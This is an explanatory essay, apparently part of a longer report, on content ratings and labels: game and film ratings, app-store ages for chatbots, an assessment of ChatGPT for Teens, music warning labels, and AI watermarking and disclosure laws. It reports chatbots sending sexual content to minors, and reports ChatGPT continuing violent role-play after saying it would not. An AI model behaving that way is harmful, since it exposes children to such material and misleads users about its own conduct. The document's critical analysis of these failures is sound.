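The publisher answers a detailed questionnaire about violence, sex, language, drugs and gambling, and sends a video of typical play and the most extreme scenes. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend an age category and content descriptors such as "Blood and Gore". They do not play the game, which may take 50 hours to finish. The main categories are Everyone, Everyone 10+, Teen (13), Mature (17) and Adults Only (18). ESRB staff compare the recommendation with earlier decisions and issue the rating, and the publisher can accept it, change the game or appeal. After release, staff play some games to check what publishers disclosed.

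This procedure depends on honest disclosure, so the ESRB penalises publishers that leave content out. Under its contracts, it can make them relabel or recall a game, and fine them up to $1 million in serious cases. Publishers accept these terms because Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo do not allow unrated games on their consoles, and most large American retailers will not stock them. These companies also generally refuse Adults Only games, so a publisher that receives that rating usually cuts content until the game qualifies for Mature.

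*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* tested the sanctions. Its developer, Rockstar Games, released it in October 2004 with a Mature rating. Rockstar had disabled a sex scene but left it on the disc, and the ESRB did not know. In June 2005 a Dutch programmer published "Hot Coffee", a modification that unlocked the scene. Rockstar at first blamed hackers, but players soon unlocked it on consoles too, which showed that it was already on the disc. On 20 July the ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only. Major chains stopped selling the game, and its publisher, Take-Two, lost tens of millions of dollars on returned copies before it could release a version without the scene.

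The ESRB then required publishers to disclose disabled content as well. But the re-rating came nine months after release, when millions of people already owned the game, and the board had learned of the scene from the public. The new rating also raised the recommended age by only one year, from 17 to 18. It punished the publisher severely, because retailers refused to sell Adults Only games, but it cannot have protected many teenagers.

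### Missing descriptors and looser standards

For *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (2004), Kevin Haninger and Kimberly Thompson played 81 games for at least an hour each. In 39 (48%), they found content that could have earned a descriptor the ESRB had not assigned. Thompson and colleagues later found the same problem in 81% of 36 Mature-rated games. A game can have a suitable age category and still lack a descriptor, so these figures do not mean that most ratings were wrong. The ESRB also does not try to list everything, and may have considered some of the content too minor to mention. But an hour of play could easily miss more serious content.

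Film rating standards have loosened over time. Thompson and Fumie Yokota compared the ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with parents' guides to their content, and found that violence, sex and swearing had increased within the same rating categories. In *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), Brad Bushman and colleagues studied 945 popular films released since 1950 and found that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985 and exceeded the level in R films by 2012. This may be partly because studios learned what the board would accept, such as shootings without much blood. Parents who remember the PG-13 films of their own childhood will underestimate what a new one contains.

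### Undercover shoppers

To test whether shops and cinemas enforced the ratings, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy Mature-rated games, tickets to R-rated films, R-rated DVDs, and CDs with the Parental Advisory label. The table shows the percentage who succeeded, from the FTC's reports on its surveys of 2000 to 2003, 2009 to early 2011, and 2012. The FTC published the 2012 results in 2013.

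| Survey | Games | Film tickets | DVDs | CDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | – | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | – | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

Game shops were at first as lax as music shops about selling restricted products to minors, but they became the strictest of all. In a page titled *FTC*, the ESRB gives much of the credit to its council of retailers, whose shops it audits twice a year. The ESRB has an interest in crediting its own work, and retailers also faced repeated FTC surveys and the threat of state laws. Still, the results for individual chains show that company policy mattered. In 2010–11, Target sold Mature-rated games to 8% of the teenagers who tried to buy them, R-rated DVDs to 61% and labelled CDs to 77%. The teenagers were the same age for all three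 products, so the difference probably lies in how seriously Target took each label.

The surveys measured only whether cashiers would sell to teenagers. They did not measure how many teenagers played Mature-rated games, which parents could buy for them. They also covered only packaged products, mostly from chain stores. Online stores usually rely on the age entered for an account, so a child who enters a false birth date or uses a parent's account may see no restriction. So although the 13% figure is good evidence about shops in 2012, it is almost no use for judging downloads today.

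### Automated ratings for downloads

Downloads also brought more games than raters could review. PEGI, the rating system used in much of Europe, once licensed about 1,500 games a year and now licenses about that many a day, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme. If three raters each spent half an hour on every game, PEGI would need about 280 people working full-time.

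In 2013 the ESRB, PEGI and the German, Brazilian and Australian rating authorities formed a coalition to automate age ratings, according to Wikipedia's *International Age Rating Coalition*. A developer answers one questionnaire, and software applies each authority's standards to the answers. The same app can therefore have different ratings in different countries, and the ratings are legally binding in some of them. Google uses this system for its Play store and notes that an authority can review an app and change its rating.

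The volume of decisions makes errors hard to catch. Australian Classification's *Latest classification decisions* lists about 3.9 million results. One, from April 2026, is an automated decision that rated the app *AI Girlfriend: Virtual Exp* as Mature Accompanied, which restricts under-15s, for strong sexual references and sexualised imagery. The developer seems to have answered frankly in that case, but a developer who wants a larger audience has a reason not to.

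*Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study that found inappropriate content in 40% of 70 children's apps. The paper suggests that Apple's ratings are more likely to be correct because its staff review apps by hand. But Apple's reviewers also miss things. According to Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent*, two child-safety groups spent 24 hours looking at apps that Apple rated for ages 4, 9 or 12 and up, and identified more than 200 with worrying content or features, including AI girlfriend apps. The groups looked mainly in categories they considered risky, so the result does not give an error rate for the whole store.

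### App-store ages for chatbots

The automated systems were designed for apps whose content a developer can describe. ESRB guidance for non-game apps has no category for chatbots. Social media apps usually receive a Teen rating, dating apps at least Mature, and streaming apps usually Teen with the descriptor "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised". A chatbot can act as a friend, a lover or a storyteller, so its rating depends partly on which of these roles its developer declares.

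Some app store ratings are hard to defend. According to PPC Land's report on a study of AI companion apps, Google Play rated *Dokichat - Romantic AI Chats* and *Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI* suitable for everyone. Each had about a million downloads. These examples were chosen by title, so they don't show how often Google's ratings are wrong. In 2025, according to 9to5Mac, Apple rated the Grok app 12+ while it included a companion called Ani that would describe sex with the user. *Grok and @grok on X*, from the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, later found the app rated 13+ in Apple's store and Teen in Google's.

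In July 2025, Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, as MacRumors (2025) reported. According to 9to5Mac, it also told developers to include replies from AI assistants and chatbots when stating how often their apps show sensitive content. Developers can only estimate that frequency for a chatbot.

In November 2026 Apple announced a simpler rule that requires an 18+ rating for any app offering romantic or sexual companions, human or virtual. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions* that all developers must declare by 12 January 2027 whether the rule covers their apps. The rule applies even if romance is a marginal part of the app, according to PCWPlus' *Az Apple csak 18 éven felülieknek engedi letölteni*. Apple can check for a companion feature much more easily than it can estimate how often a chatbot flirts.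 However, the rule can miss apps that declare no such feature but whose chatbots take up a romance when a user starts one.

App stores sometimes disagree on whether to remove a product. Apple removed Talkie, a companion app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Google's American store still rated it Teen on 28 November (Kowalski, 2026, *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*).

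### Proposals to rate chatbots

An article in ProMarket, published by a University of Chicago research centre, proposes a voluntary rating system for AI modelled on Hollywood's. Developers would submit their products to an independent body, which could, for example, certify them as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Industry, regulators, consumer groups and academics would share control of the body, and state attorneys general would pursue companies that misstated their ratings. The article argues that one national standard would cost small companies less than many different state laws.

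The paper attributes the success of film ratings to public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations. This explanation omits the cinemas, which enforced the ratings at the door and often refused unrated films. A chatbot developer that expected a bad rating could decline to take part, and low participation had undermined the 1948 comics code. The proposal would need an app store or a school system to refuse unrated chatbots, which would give that gatekeeper a great deal of power over small developers.

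Games also offer a different model, which rates a product's design as well as its content. In June, PEGI (2026) introduced criteria for features such as unrestricted chat and rewards for playing every day. The ESRB does not plan to raise its ratings for such features, according to TechSpot. A board could rate a chatbot similarly, based on whether it has a romantic persona, remembers personal disclosures or sends messages to bring users back. The developer chooses these features in advance, so a rater can check them much as they would check a game.

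### What a rater can examine

A rater can also read the developer's rules for the chatbot, test its parental controls and hold sample conversations. The sample conversations are the hardest to interpret because the chatbot's outputs vary. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a rater who runs 100 independent tests has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no dangerous replies. The rater would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In a million real conversations, the same chatbot would give about 1,000 dangerous replies.

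Small samples also made the results of store checks uncertain. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy a Mature-rated game, but a chain that sold to up to 8% of such buyers could plausibly have had the same result.

Raters' test conversations are rarely independent of one another. If one adult types a hundred versions of the same question, all of them can miss a failure that appears only after a lonely teenager has been chatting for two hours. Raters can deliberately look for weak points, which finds failures sooner but does not show how often ordinary users encounter them. Outsiders could learn this from the developer's records if they could examine them without exposing users' private conversations.

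A rating also applies only to the version tested, and an AI developer can change its model overnight. A useful rating would therefore include the version, settings and test date, and the rater would have to repeat the tests after any major change.

### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of restrictions and features for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. They include alerts to parents about dangerous conversations, a study mode that gives hints instead of answers, and limits on friend-like language. On 7 October, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

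The testers ran a set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated them on teenage accounts after the launch, for more than 4,000 prompts in all. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 prompts about mental health called for a crisis hotline, a health professional or another medical resource. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for recognising clear crisis disclosures, because missing one could be fatal.

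ChatGPT offered some such resource in 77% of the 201 cases before the launch and 74% after it. Both figures are well below 95%, and the drop between them is about six replies, which could easily be chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, which is less likely to be chance. That share fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. Replies that urged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, so a reply without a hotline did not necessarily leave a teenager without help.

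Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these differences. It also did not measure how often its scorers agreed. The evidence that ChatGPT missed many crises is therefore stronger than the evidence that the teen settings made it worse.

ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm, and it refused every direct request for romantic or sexual role-play. But when a tester asked whether it was cheating on them, it answered as their partner. It also continued violent scenes after saying it would not, although OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid first-person violent role-play.

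OpenAI and Common Sense Media disagree most sharply about whether the alerts to parents work. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that the accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed most of the testing might have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

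Common Sense Media did not say how many of those older accounts there were, and the number matters. If there were five, the lack of alerts would be consistent with a system that sends an alert in up to 45% of such conversations. Even that rate would be poor for explicit talk of suicide. The delay is also a defect, since OpenAI mentioned it on its help page only after reviewing the draft assessment. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations and not on how serious a message is, but this is a guess because it received only four alerts in all its testing.

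OpenAI says it also estimates users' ages, so that teenagers who register as adults still receive the protections. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds told ChatGPT they were 13 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage protections. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the system deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. The test was therefore too short to show that the system never works, but it does show that a 13-year-old can spend a week without the full protections.

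Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in study mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. In the tests, ChatGPT then completed every homework assignment. OpenAI told Fried that it had intended this flexibility. Parents who expect Study Hours to keep teenagers in study mode will be disappointed, but whether it should do so is a disagreement about the feature's purpose, which further testing can't settle.

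OpenAI also said that its own, larger dataset showed more hotline resources appearing to under-18s during the test period. That figure would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or discussed a crisis, so it does not show what share of those who needed a hotline received one. OpenAI could answer the criticism better by publishing that share. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. This rating shows little sign of the leniency one would normally suspect from such funding, though an advocacy group may also benefit from an alarming result.

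The overall label hides much of this detail. Common Sense Media does not average its scores, so that good results on homework cannot offset a failure on suicide. But it has given ChatGPT and Grok the same "Unacceptable" label, according to its *Youth AI Safety Institute*, and a parent comparing the labels would not learn that ChatGPT refused direct requests for sexual role-play. The ESRB's descriptors give parents that kind of information about games, though they sometimes omit things.

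## Warning labels and AI disclosure labels

The record industry uses a Parental Advisory label to warn of explicit content. It never adopted age ratings, and no board listens to a record before it goes on sale. AI disclosure labels mark content that an AI system made or altered. They require even less judgment about the content because they concern only its origin.

### The 1985 campaign

Tipper Gore, the wife of Senator Al Gore, helped found the Parents Music Resource Center (PMRC) in May 1985. She had bought her daughter a Prince album and was shocked that one song, "Darling Nikki", mentioned masturbation. The group listed 15 objectionable songs, soon known as the "Filthy Fifteen", and gave each a letter: X for sex or profanity, V for violence, D/A for drugs or alcohol, and O for the occult. It wanted record companies to rate albums much as Hollywood rated films. It also asked them to print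 lyrics on album covers and reconsider the contracts of performers who behaved violently or sexually on stage. It wanted shops to keep explicit covers under the counter and broadcasters to stop showing explicit videos.

Letter codes require someone to interpret each song. In Ultimate Classic Rock's *Rockers Testify in the Parents Music Resource Center Senate Hearings*, Dee Snider of the metal band Twisted Sister recalls that Gore thought "Under the Blade" was about sadomasochism and bondage. Snider had written it about his guitarist's throat operation.

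The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 19 September 1985. Witnesses for the PMRC showed slides of album covers and read lyrics aloud, according to Michigan Public's *Tipper Gore, Twisted Sister and the fight to put warning labels* (2025). Snider, Frank Zappa and John Denver spoke against the campaign. Gore called labelling "little more than truth in packaging". In testimony reproduced by New York Historical, the PMRC said it did not want legislation. Senator James Exon asked why, then, the committee was holding a hearing.

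The hearing did put pressure on the record companies. Several of the PMRC's members were married to senators or senior officials, and the companies wanted Congress to approve a royalty on blank tapes, as Zappa pointed out in his testimony. The companies gave way within six weeks, according to Baptist News Global. Under an agreement announced on 1 November, a company releasing an explicit album could print either a warning or the lyrics on the cover. The PMRC did not get its letter ratings or most of its other demands.

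Record companies worded and placed their warnings differently, and some were hard to notice. By early 1990, legislators in about 20 states had proposed compulsory labels. The companies' trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), then introduced the uniform black-and-white label, and many sponsors dropped their bills. Louisiana's legislature passed a labeling bill anyway, but the governor vetoed it.

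### Who applies the music label

The record company decides whether an album needs the label, usually after talking to the artist. The RIAA owns the design and, in its published guidelines, tells companies to consider context and current social standards. It does not review the recordings or fine a company that omits the label.

This makes the system cheap to run, and it can handle any number of releases. But two companies may treat similar songs differently, and parents learn little from the label because the same notice can cover a few swear words or a detailed description of a murder. The PMRC's letter ratings would have distinguished between them, but would also have led to more arguments like the one over "Under the Blade".

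Online music shops and streaming services use a data tag instead of a sticker. The record company or distributor states whether a song is explicit when delivering it, and the service displays an "E" or the word "explicit" beside the title. Spotify says it relies on this information from rights holders. The tag applies to single songs, so one explicit track no longer marks a whole album. Parents can also set an account to block every tagged song, which was not possible with a sticker. The filter depends on honest tagging, and a child can avoid it by opening a separate account.

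### Refused by shops, prosecuted in Florida

Gore had assured senators that labelling was not censorship, because the government would not make anything unavailable. But shops could decide not to stock albums that carried the label. Walmart, for many years one of the largest music retailers in the United States, refused to sell them, and record companies made edited versions that it would stock. In 2009 the rock band Green Day declined to edit *21st Century Breakdown*, so Walmart did not sell it. The album reached number one anyway, but a little-known band would have found it harder to give up those sales. The label put some of the same pressure on musicians as wholesalers had put on comics publishers, although music fans could buy from many other shops.

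A warning label also gave no protection from prosecution. The Miami rap group 2 Live Crew released *As Nasty As They Wanna Be* in 1989 with a warning on the cover, and sold an edited version as well. In early 1990, Nick Navarro, the sheriff of Broward County in Florida, got a local judge to make a preliminary finding that the album was probably obscene. Deputies then warned record shops that anyone who sold it could face arrest, and the group sued.

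Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene only if it appeals to a morbid interest in sex, depicts sex in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. On 6 June 1990, the federal judge Jose Gonzalez ruled that the album met all three conditions, the first time a federal court had found a record obscene. Gonzalez also found that the sheriff had acted unlawfully by scaring shops out of selling it before any proper hearing. Two days later, deputies arrested Charles Freeman, a shop owner who had kept selling the album, and soon afterwards arrested members of the group for performing its songs at a club. Juries convicted Freeman and acquitted the musicians.

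A federal appeals court reversed the obscenity ruling in 1992. The group's experts had testified to the album's artistic value, while the sheriff had offered little more than the recording. The prosecution relied on ordinary obscenity law and might have happened without any label. But record companies that had accepted warnings to calm the controversy found that officials could still treat a labelled record as illegal.

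### Whether warnings deter or attract

A label can affect the child as well as the parent. Psychologists say a warning or restriction has a "forbidden fruit" effect when it makes content more appealing and a "tainted fruit" effect when it makes content less appealing. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested both in 1996 by showing students descriptions of violent films with and without warnings. The warnings increased the students' interest in watching the films.

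The best-known study of games came from the Netherlands in 2009. Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues gave 310 children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of invented games with European age ratings and content labels, and asked how much they wanted to play them. According to HealthDay, children of all ages were more interested in games with restrictive age labels or violence labels, and the preference for violence labels was particularly strong among boys. Fox News' *Study kids drawn to restricted video games* reports that violence labels appealed most to children who tended to do the opposite of what they were told.

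Gosselt et al. (2012), in *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect*, cite a review by Bushman and Joanne Cantor, which found that warnings attracted children aged 8 to 17 but suggested they might put off children under 8. Gosselt et al.'s own Dutch study found that warnings attracted even 7- and 8-year-olds. Peter Christenson, however, found in 1992 that young adolescents liked an album slightly less when it carried the music warning label.

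None of these studies measured what children later bought or played. Children rating an invented game have only its description and label to go on, while in a shop they also consider what their friends play, so the studies probably exaggerate the label's influence. A label that makes a game more tempting can still reduce how many children get it if parents and cashiers act on it. By 2012 it was reasonable to hope they would do so for games, but that year shops still sold labelled CDs to nearly half of the teenagers the government sent to try to buy them. The case for a label that might also attract children was therefore weaker for music.

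### Labels about origin

A Parental Advisory label reflects a judgment about what is in a song, whereas an AI disclosure label reflects only how someone made the content. A harmless AI picture of a garden would carry a disclosure label, but a real photograph with a false caption would not. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on social media labels, separates "process-based" labels, which describe how content was produced, from "harm-based" labels, which warn that it might mislead.

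An advantage of labeling origin is that it is a matter of fact, so nobody has to interpret the content, as they would to decide whether a song is about bondage or surgery. But anyone can check a lyric by listening, while people often can't tell an image's origin by looking, so a disclosure system needs a mark that stays with the content. There are several ways to make one.

The simplest form of disclosure is a visible label. A developer can print "AI-generated" on an image, but anyone can then crop the label out or paint over it. A social network can instead display a notice beside the post. That notice is not part of the image file, so it disappears when someone downloads the image and shares it elsewhere.

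Metadata, or information stored with a file, can hold more detail than a label. Under an open standard called C2PA, the software that makes an image writes a note about the image's origin. It computes a hash, which is a short code that changes if the image data changes. It also signs the note with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the note, and recompute the hash to detect alterations. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but a screenshot produces a new file without the note, and many platforms delete metadata when users upload pictures.

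Software watermarks an image by making tiny changes to its pixels, which viewers cannot see but a matching detector can recognise. The watermark usually survives compression or a screenshot, though heavy editing can destroy it.

### How a text watermark works

Plain text has no pixels to alter and loses its metadata when copied and pasted. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and picks among them at random. To add a watermark, the system replaces the usual random numbers with ones derived from a secret key and the preceding words. Someone with the key can then test whether a text's word choices match it.

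A simplified scheme shows how such a test can work. At each step, the system draws two candidate words according to the model's usual probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin, and picks a candidate with a 1 if either has it. When the candidates are different words, the chosen word has a 1 with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 in unmarked text.

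Over 100 such choices, a watermarked text would have about 75 ones and an unmarked text about 50. An unmarked text would reach 75 by chance less than one time in a million. Over ten choices, though, an unmarked text would have seven or more ones about one time in six, so a detector provides very little evidence of whether a short message is watermarked.

The watermark is also weak where few next words are plausible. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both candidates would be "Mathematica", so the key would make no difference. Factual passages and computer code therefore contain less of the watermark. According to Anthropic, light editing probably leaves the watermark detectable, but rewriting every word removes it.

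Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by people could get an AI watermark if companies use Claude to tidy, translate or format them. The risk is small for proofreading, because Claude chooses only a few words, but real for translation, where it chooses all of them. A detector cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited, so a teacher or employer should not treat a positive result as proof that someone did none of the work.

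Some critics also objected that a watermark must make the writing worse. Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked replies and found no significant difference. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of Europe's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

The presence of any of these marks is more informative than its absence. An unmarked image might be a photograph, an AI image that has lost its mark, or the output of an open-weight model whose user turned the marking off. Text with no detected mark may also come from another company's model, for which the detector has no key.

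### Europe's marking and labelling rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides labeling duties between providers, who offer an AI system, and deployers, who use one professionally. Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic content that would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

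These duties began on 2 August 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that legislators gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, but did not delay deployers' duties. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) notes that this extension has now ended. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

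The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, and later confirmed that companies could use it to show compliance. Because no single technique is reliable enough, the code generally requires two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and texts under 200 tokens (about 150 words) need none. Providers must also offer a detection tool, normally for free. By 2 February 2027, their watermark detectors must work together, so someone checking an image does not have to try each company's tool.

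The code includes optional icons for visible labels. In user tests, people noticed and understood an icon better when it included a word such as "modified". Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) adds that audio-only content can carry a spoken notice instead.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Its list does not include xAI, whose chatbot Grok produced the sexualised images on X. The law still applies to companies that do not sign, but they have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

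The exemption for reviewed text will be hard to check. A publisher must name the person responsible and document its review process, but it does not have to record each review. An editor who glances at an AI article for ten seconds could therefore claim the same exemption as one who verifies every sentence.

The larger gap is that the mark may not reach the viewer. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, platforms that merely host other people's content generally do not count as deployers. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can fully meet its marking duty while someone who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The objection is fair for images shared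 privately. For public posts, what viewers learn depends on whether the platform reads and displays the mark.

### China and California

China gives platforms a larger role. Its labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to add both visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares AI use, they must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This last step can catch images stripped of their metadata, but detection software will sometimes flag real photographs. Users can also ask an AI service for output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling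 it and the service keeps a record.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Legislators passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It first applied to providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users, who had to embed hidden marks, offer users an optional visible label, and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). State authorities can seek penalties, but individuals cannot sue under the law.

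California changed the law again on 30 September, less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the million-user threshold, so small developers must now comply too, and ended the duty to offer a visible label. Hidden marks are still required, and they must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. That is a demanding standard for metadata, because taking a screenshot removes it.

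The 2025 amendment gave large platforms until 1 January 2027 to start detecting these marks and showing users whether content was AI-generated, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. Without that step, most Californians would never see the information that developers must now embed. Compulsory visible labels also face a legal obstacle in the United States, where courts have blocked some of California's rules on election deepfakes.

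### Music services, game stores and social networks

Some platforms introduced AI labels before any law required them. In June 2025, Deezer, a French streaming service, began using its own detection software to tag albums that contain AI-generated songs. By November it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, roughly a third of new uploads. Spotify announced a system closer to the explicit tag in September 2025. It would display information about AI use in the credits, but only when artists or their distributors supplied it. Spotify's credits can describe partial uses, such as AI vocals on a song that people wrote, but a dishonest uploader can leave them blank. Deezer's software can detect undisclosed AI use, though it may make mistakes.

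Steam, the largest store for computer games, has required developers to disclose AI content since January 2024. Its form separates material made with AI during development from material that AI generates during play, and for the latter, developers must describe how they prevent illegal content. Tim Sweeney, the head of the rival company Epic Games, argued in 2025 that such labels made no sense in game stores because AI would soon be involved in nearly all game production. A label on almost every game would give buyers little information, but his objection applies less to Steam's disclosure of live generation, which alerts parents to content that no rating board could have reviewed.

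Social networks promised labels earlier but applied them poorly. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025, and the platforms labelled only 30% of them. In October that year, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, including its C2PA metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Because it used a single video, the Post's test is weaker evidence than Indicator's of how often platforms fail. Both tests took place before the European duties began, so they do not measure current compliance.

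Platforms also make the opposite mistake of labelling real images as AI-made. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced its labelling plans in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). It soon labelled real photographs "Made with AI" because their metadata showed that a photographer had used an AI tool for a small edit. After complaints, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was less misleading but also less informative about the wholly artificial images that had prompted the policy.

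### Effects on belief, persuasion and sharing

People tend to think less of content when they know that AI made it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a proposed policy and told half of them that AI had generated it. Those who saw the label considered the article less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but supported it just as much. The sample was drawn randomly from the population, whereas most earlier experiments used volunteer panels. Some of those earlier experiments had found no effect on credibility.

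The result on support fits an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, published in 2025. They gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, telling some that AI wrote it, others that a human expert did, and the rest nothing about the author. Most believed the label they were given, but it didn't significantly affect how much the argument changed their views. Labels are therefore a poor remedy for the persuasive chatbots that worry election researchers, although they still let people know whether AI wrote what they are reading.

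The evidence on whether labels reduce sharing is mixed. Uuk's newsletter cites an expert who thinks engagement with media drops significantly once people know it is AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labelling misleading posts as AI-generated reduced belief in them but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Warnings that a post might mislead, with or without an AI label, were better at reducing sharing. Many people share a picture because they find it funny, even if they know AI made it.

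Labels can also make unlabelled content seem more trustworthy. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that it persists even after participants receive an explanation of the labelling policy. Researchers first found the effect with warnings on disputed news, but *Unspectacular Feed* reports something similar with AI labels. In that study, labelling AI images made participants less likely to believe claims illustrated with those images, whether the claims were true or false, because participants treated the label as a judgement on the claim itself. It also made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

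If a platform misses most AI-generated images, the lack of a label is only slight evidence that an image is authentic. Suppose 20 of every 100 images in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 30% of those, as in Indicator's test. That leaves 94 unlabelled images, 14 of them AI-generated. An unlabelled image then has an 85% chance of being authentic, up from 80% with no labelling. Viewers who assume that the platform labels every AI image would put the chance at 100%. If the platform labelled 90% of AI images, the chance would be about 98% and that assumption would be nearly right, though an authentic image can still have a false caption.

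An accurate label can also hurt artists and publishers who aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tended to attribute the pictures they liked to human artists, whether or not a human had made them. It also cites evidence that people rate a work lower when they learn, after forming a first impression, that AI made it. This is closer to a "tainted fruit" effect, where a label puts people off, than a "forbidden fruit" effect, where it attracts them. It gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. Record companies had a similar reason to avoid the Parental Advisory label when Walmart would not stock albums that carried it.

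## When industry self-regulation holds

Comics publishers wrote a code in 1948 but had stopped enforcing it by 1950. The code they wrote in 1954 governed most American comics for decades. Economists explain such differences by comparing what a firm gains from following a shared code with what it gains from ignoring the code while its competitors follow it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose legislators have a 0.5 probability of passing a statute that would cost each firm 100. Without a code, each firm expects to lose 50. If every firm adopts a code, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected loss to 20, a saving of 30. Complying costs 10, so each firm expects to be 20 better off.

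Suppose one firm ignores the code. It saves the 10 and gains 8 in sales to customers who want what its competitors no longer offer. Its defection also raises the probability of a statute from 0.20 to 0.23, which costs it 3 and leaves a net gain of 15.

| Situation | Expected cost of statute | Cost of compliance | Extra sales | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
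| Every firm complies | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| This firm alone defects | 23 | 0 | 8 | 15 |

Every firm has the same temptation to defect, and if they all do, each again faces an expected loss of 50. To sustain the code, a gatekeeper must impose a penalty above 15, or above 30 if a defector has only an even chance of being caught. Comics wholesalers and console makers penalized defectors by refusing to handle products that lacked the seal or the rating.

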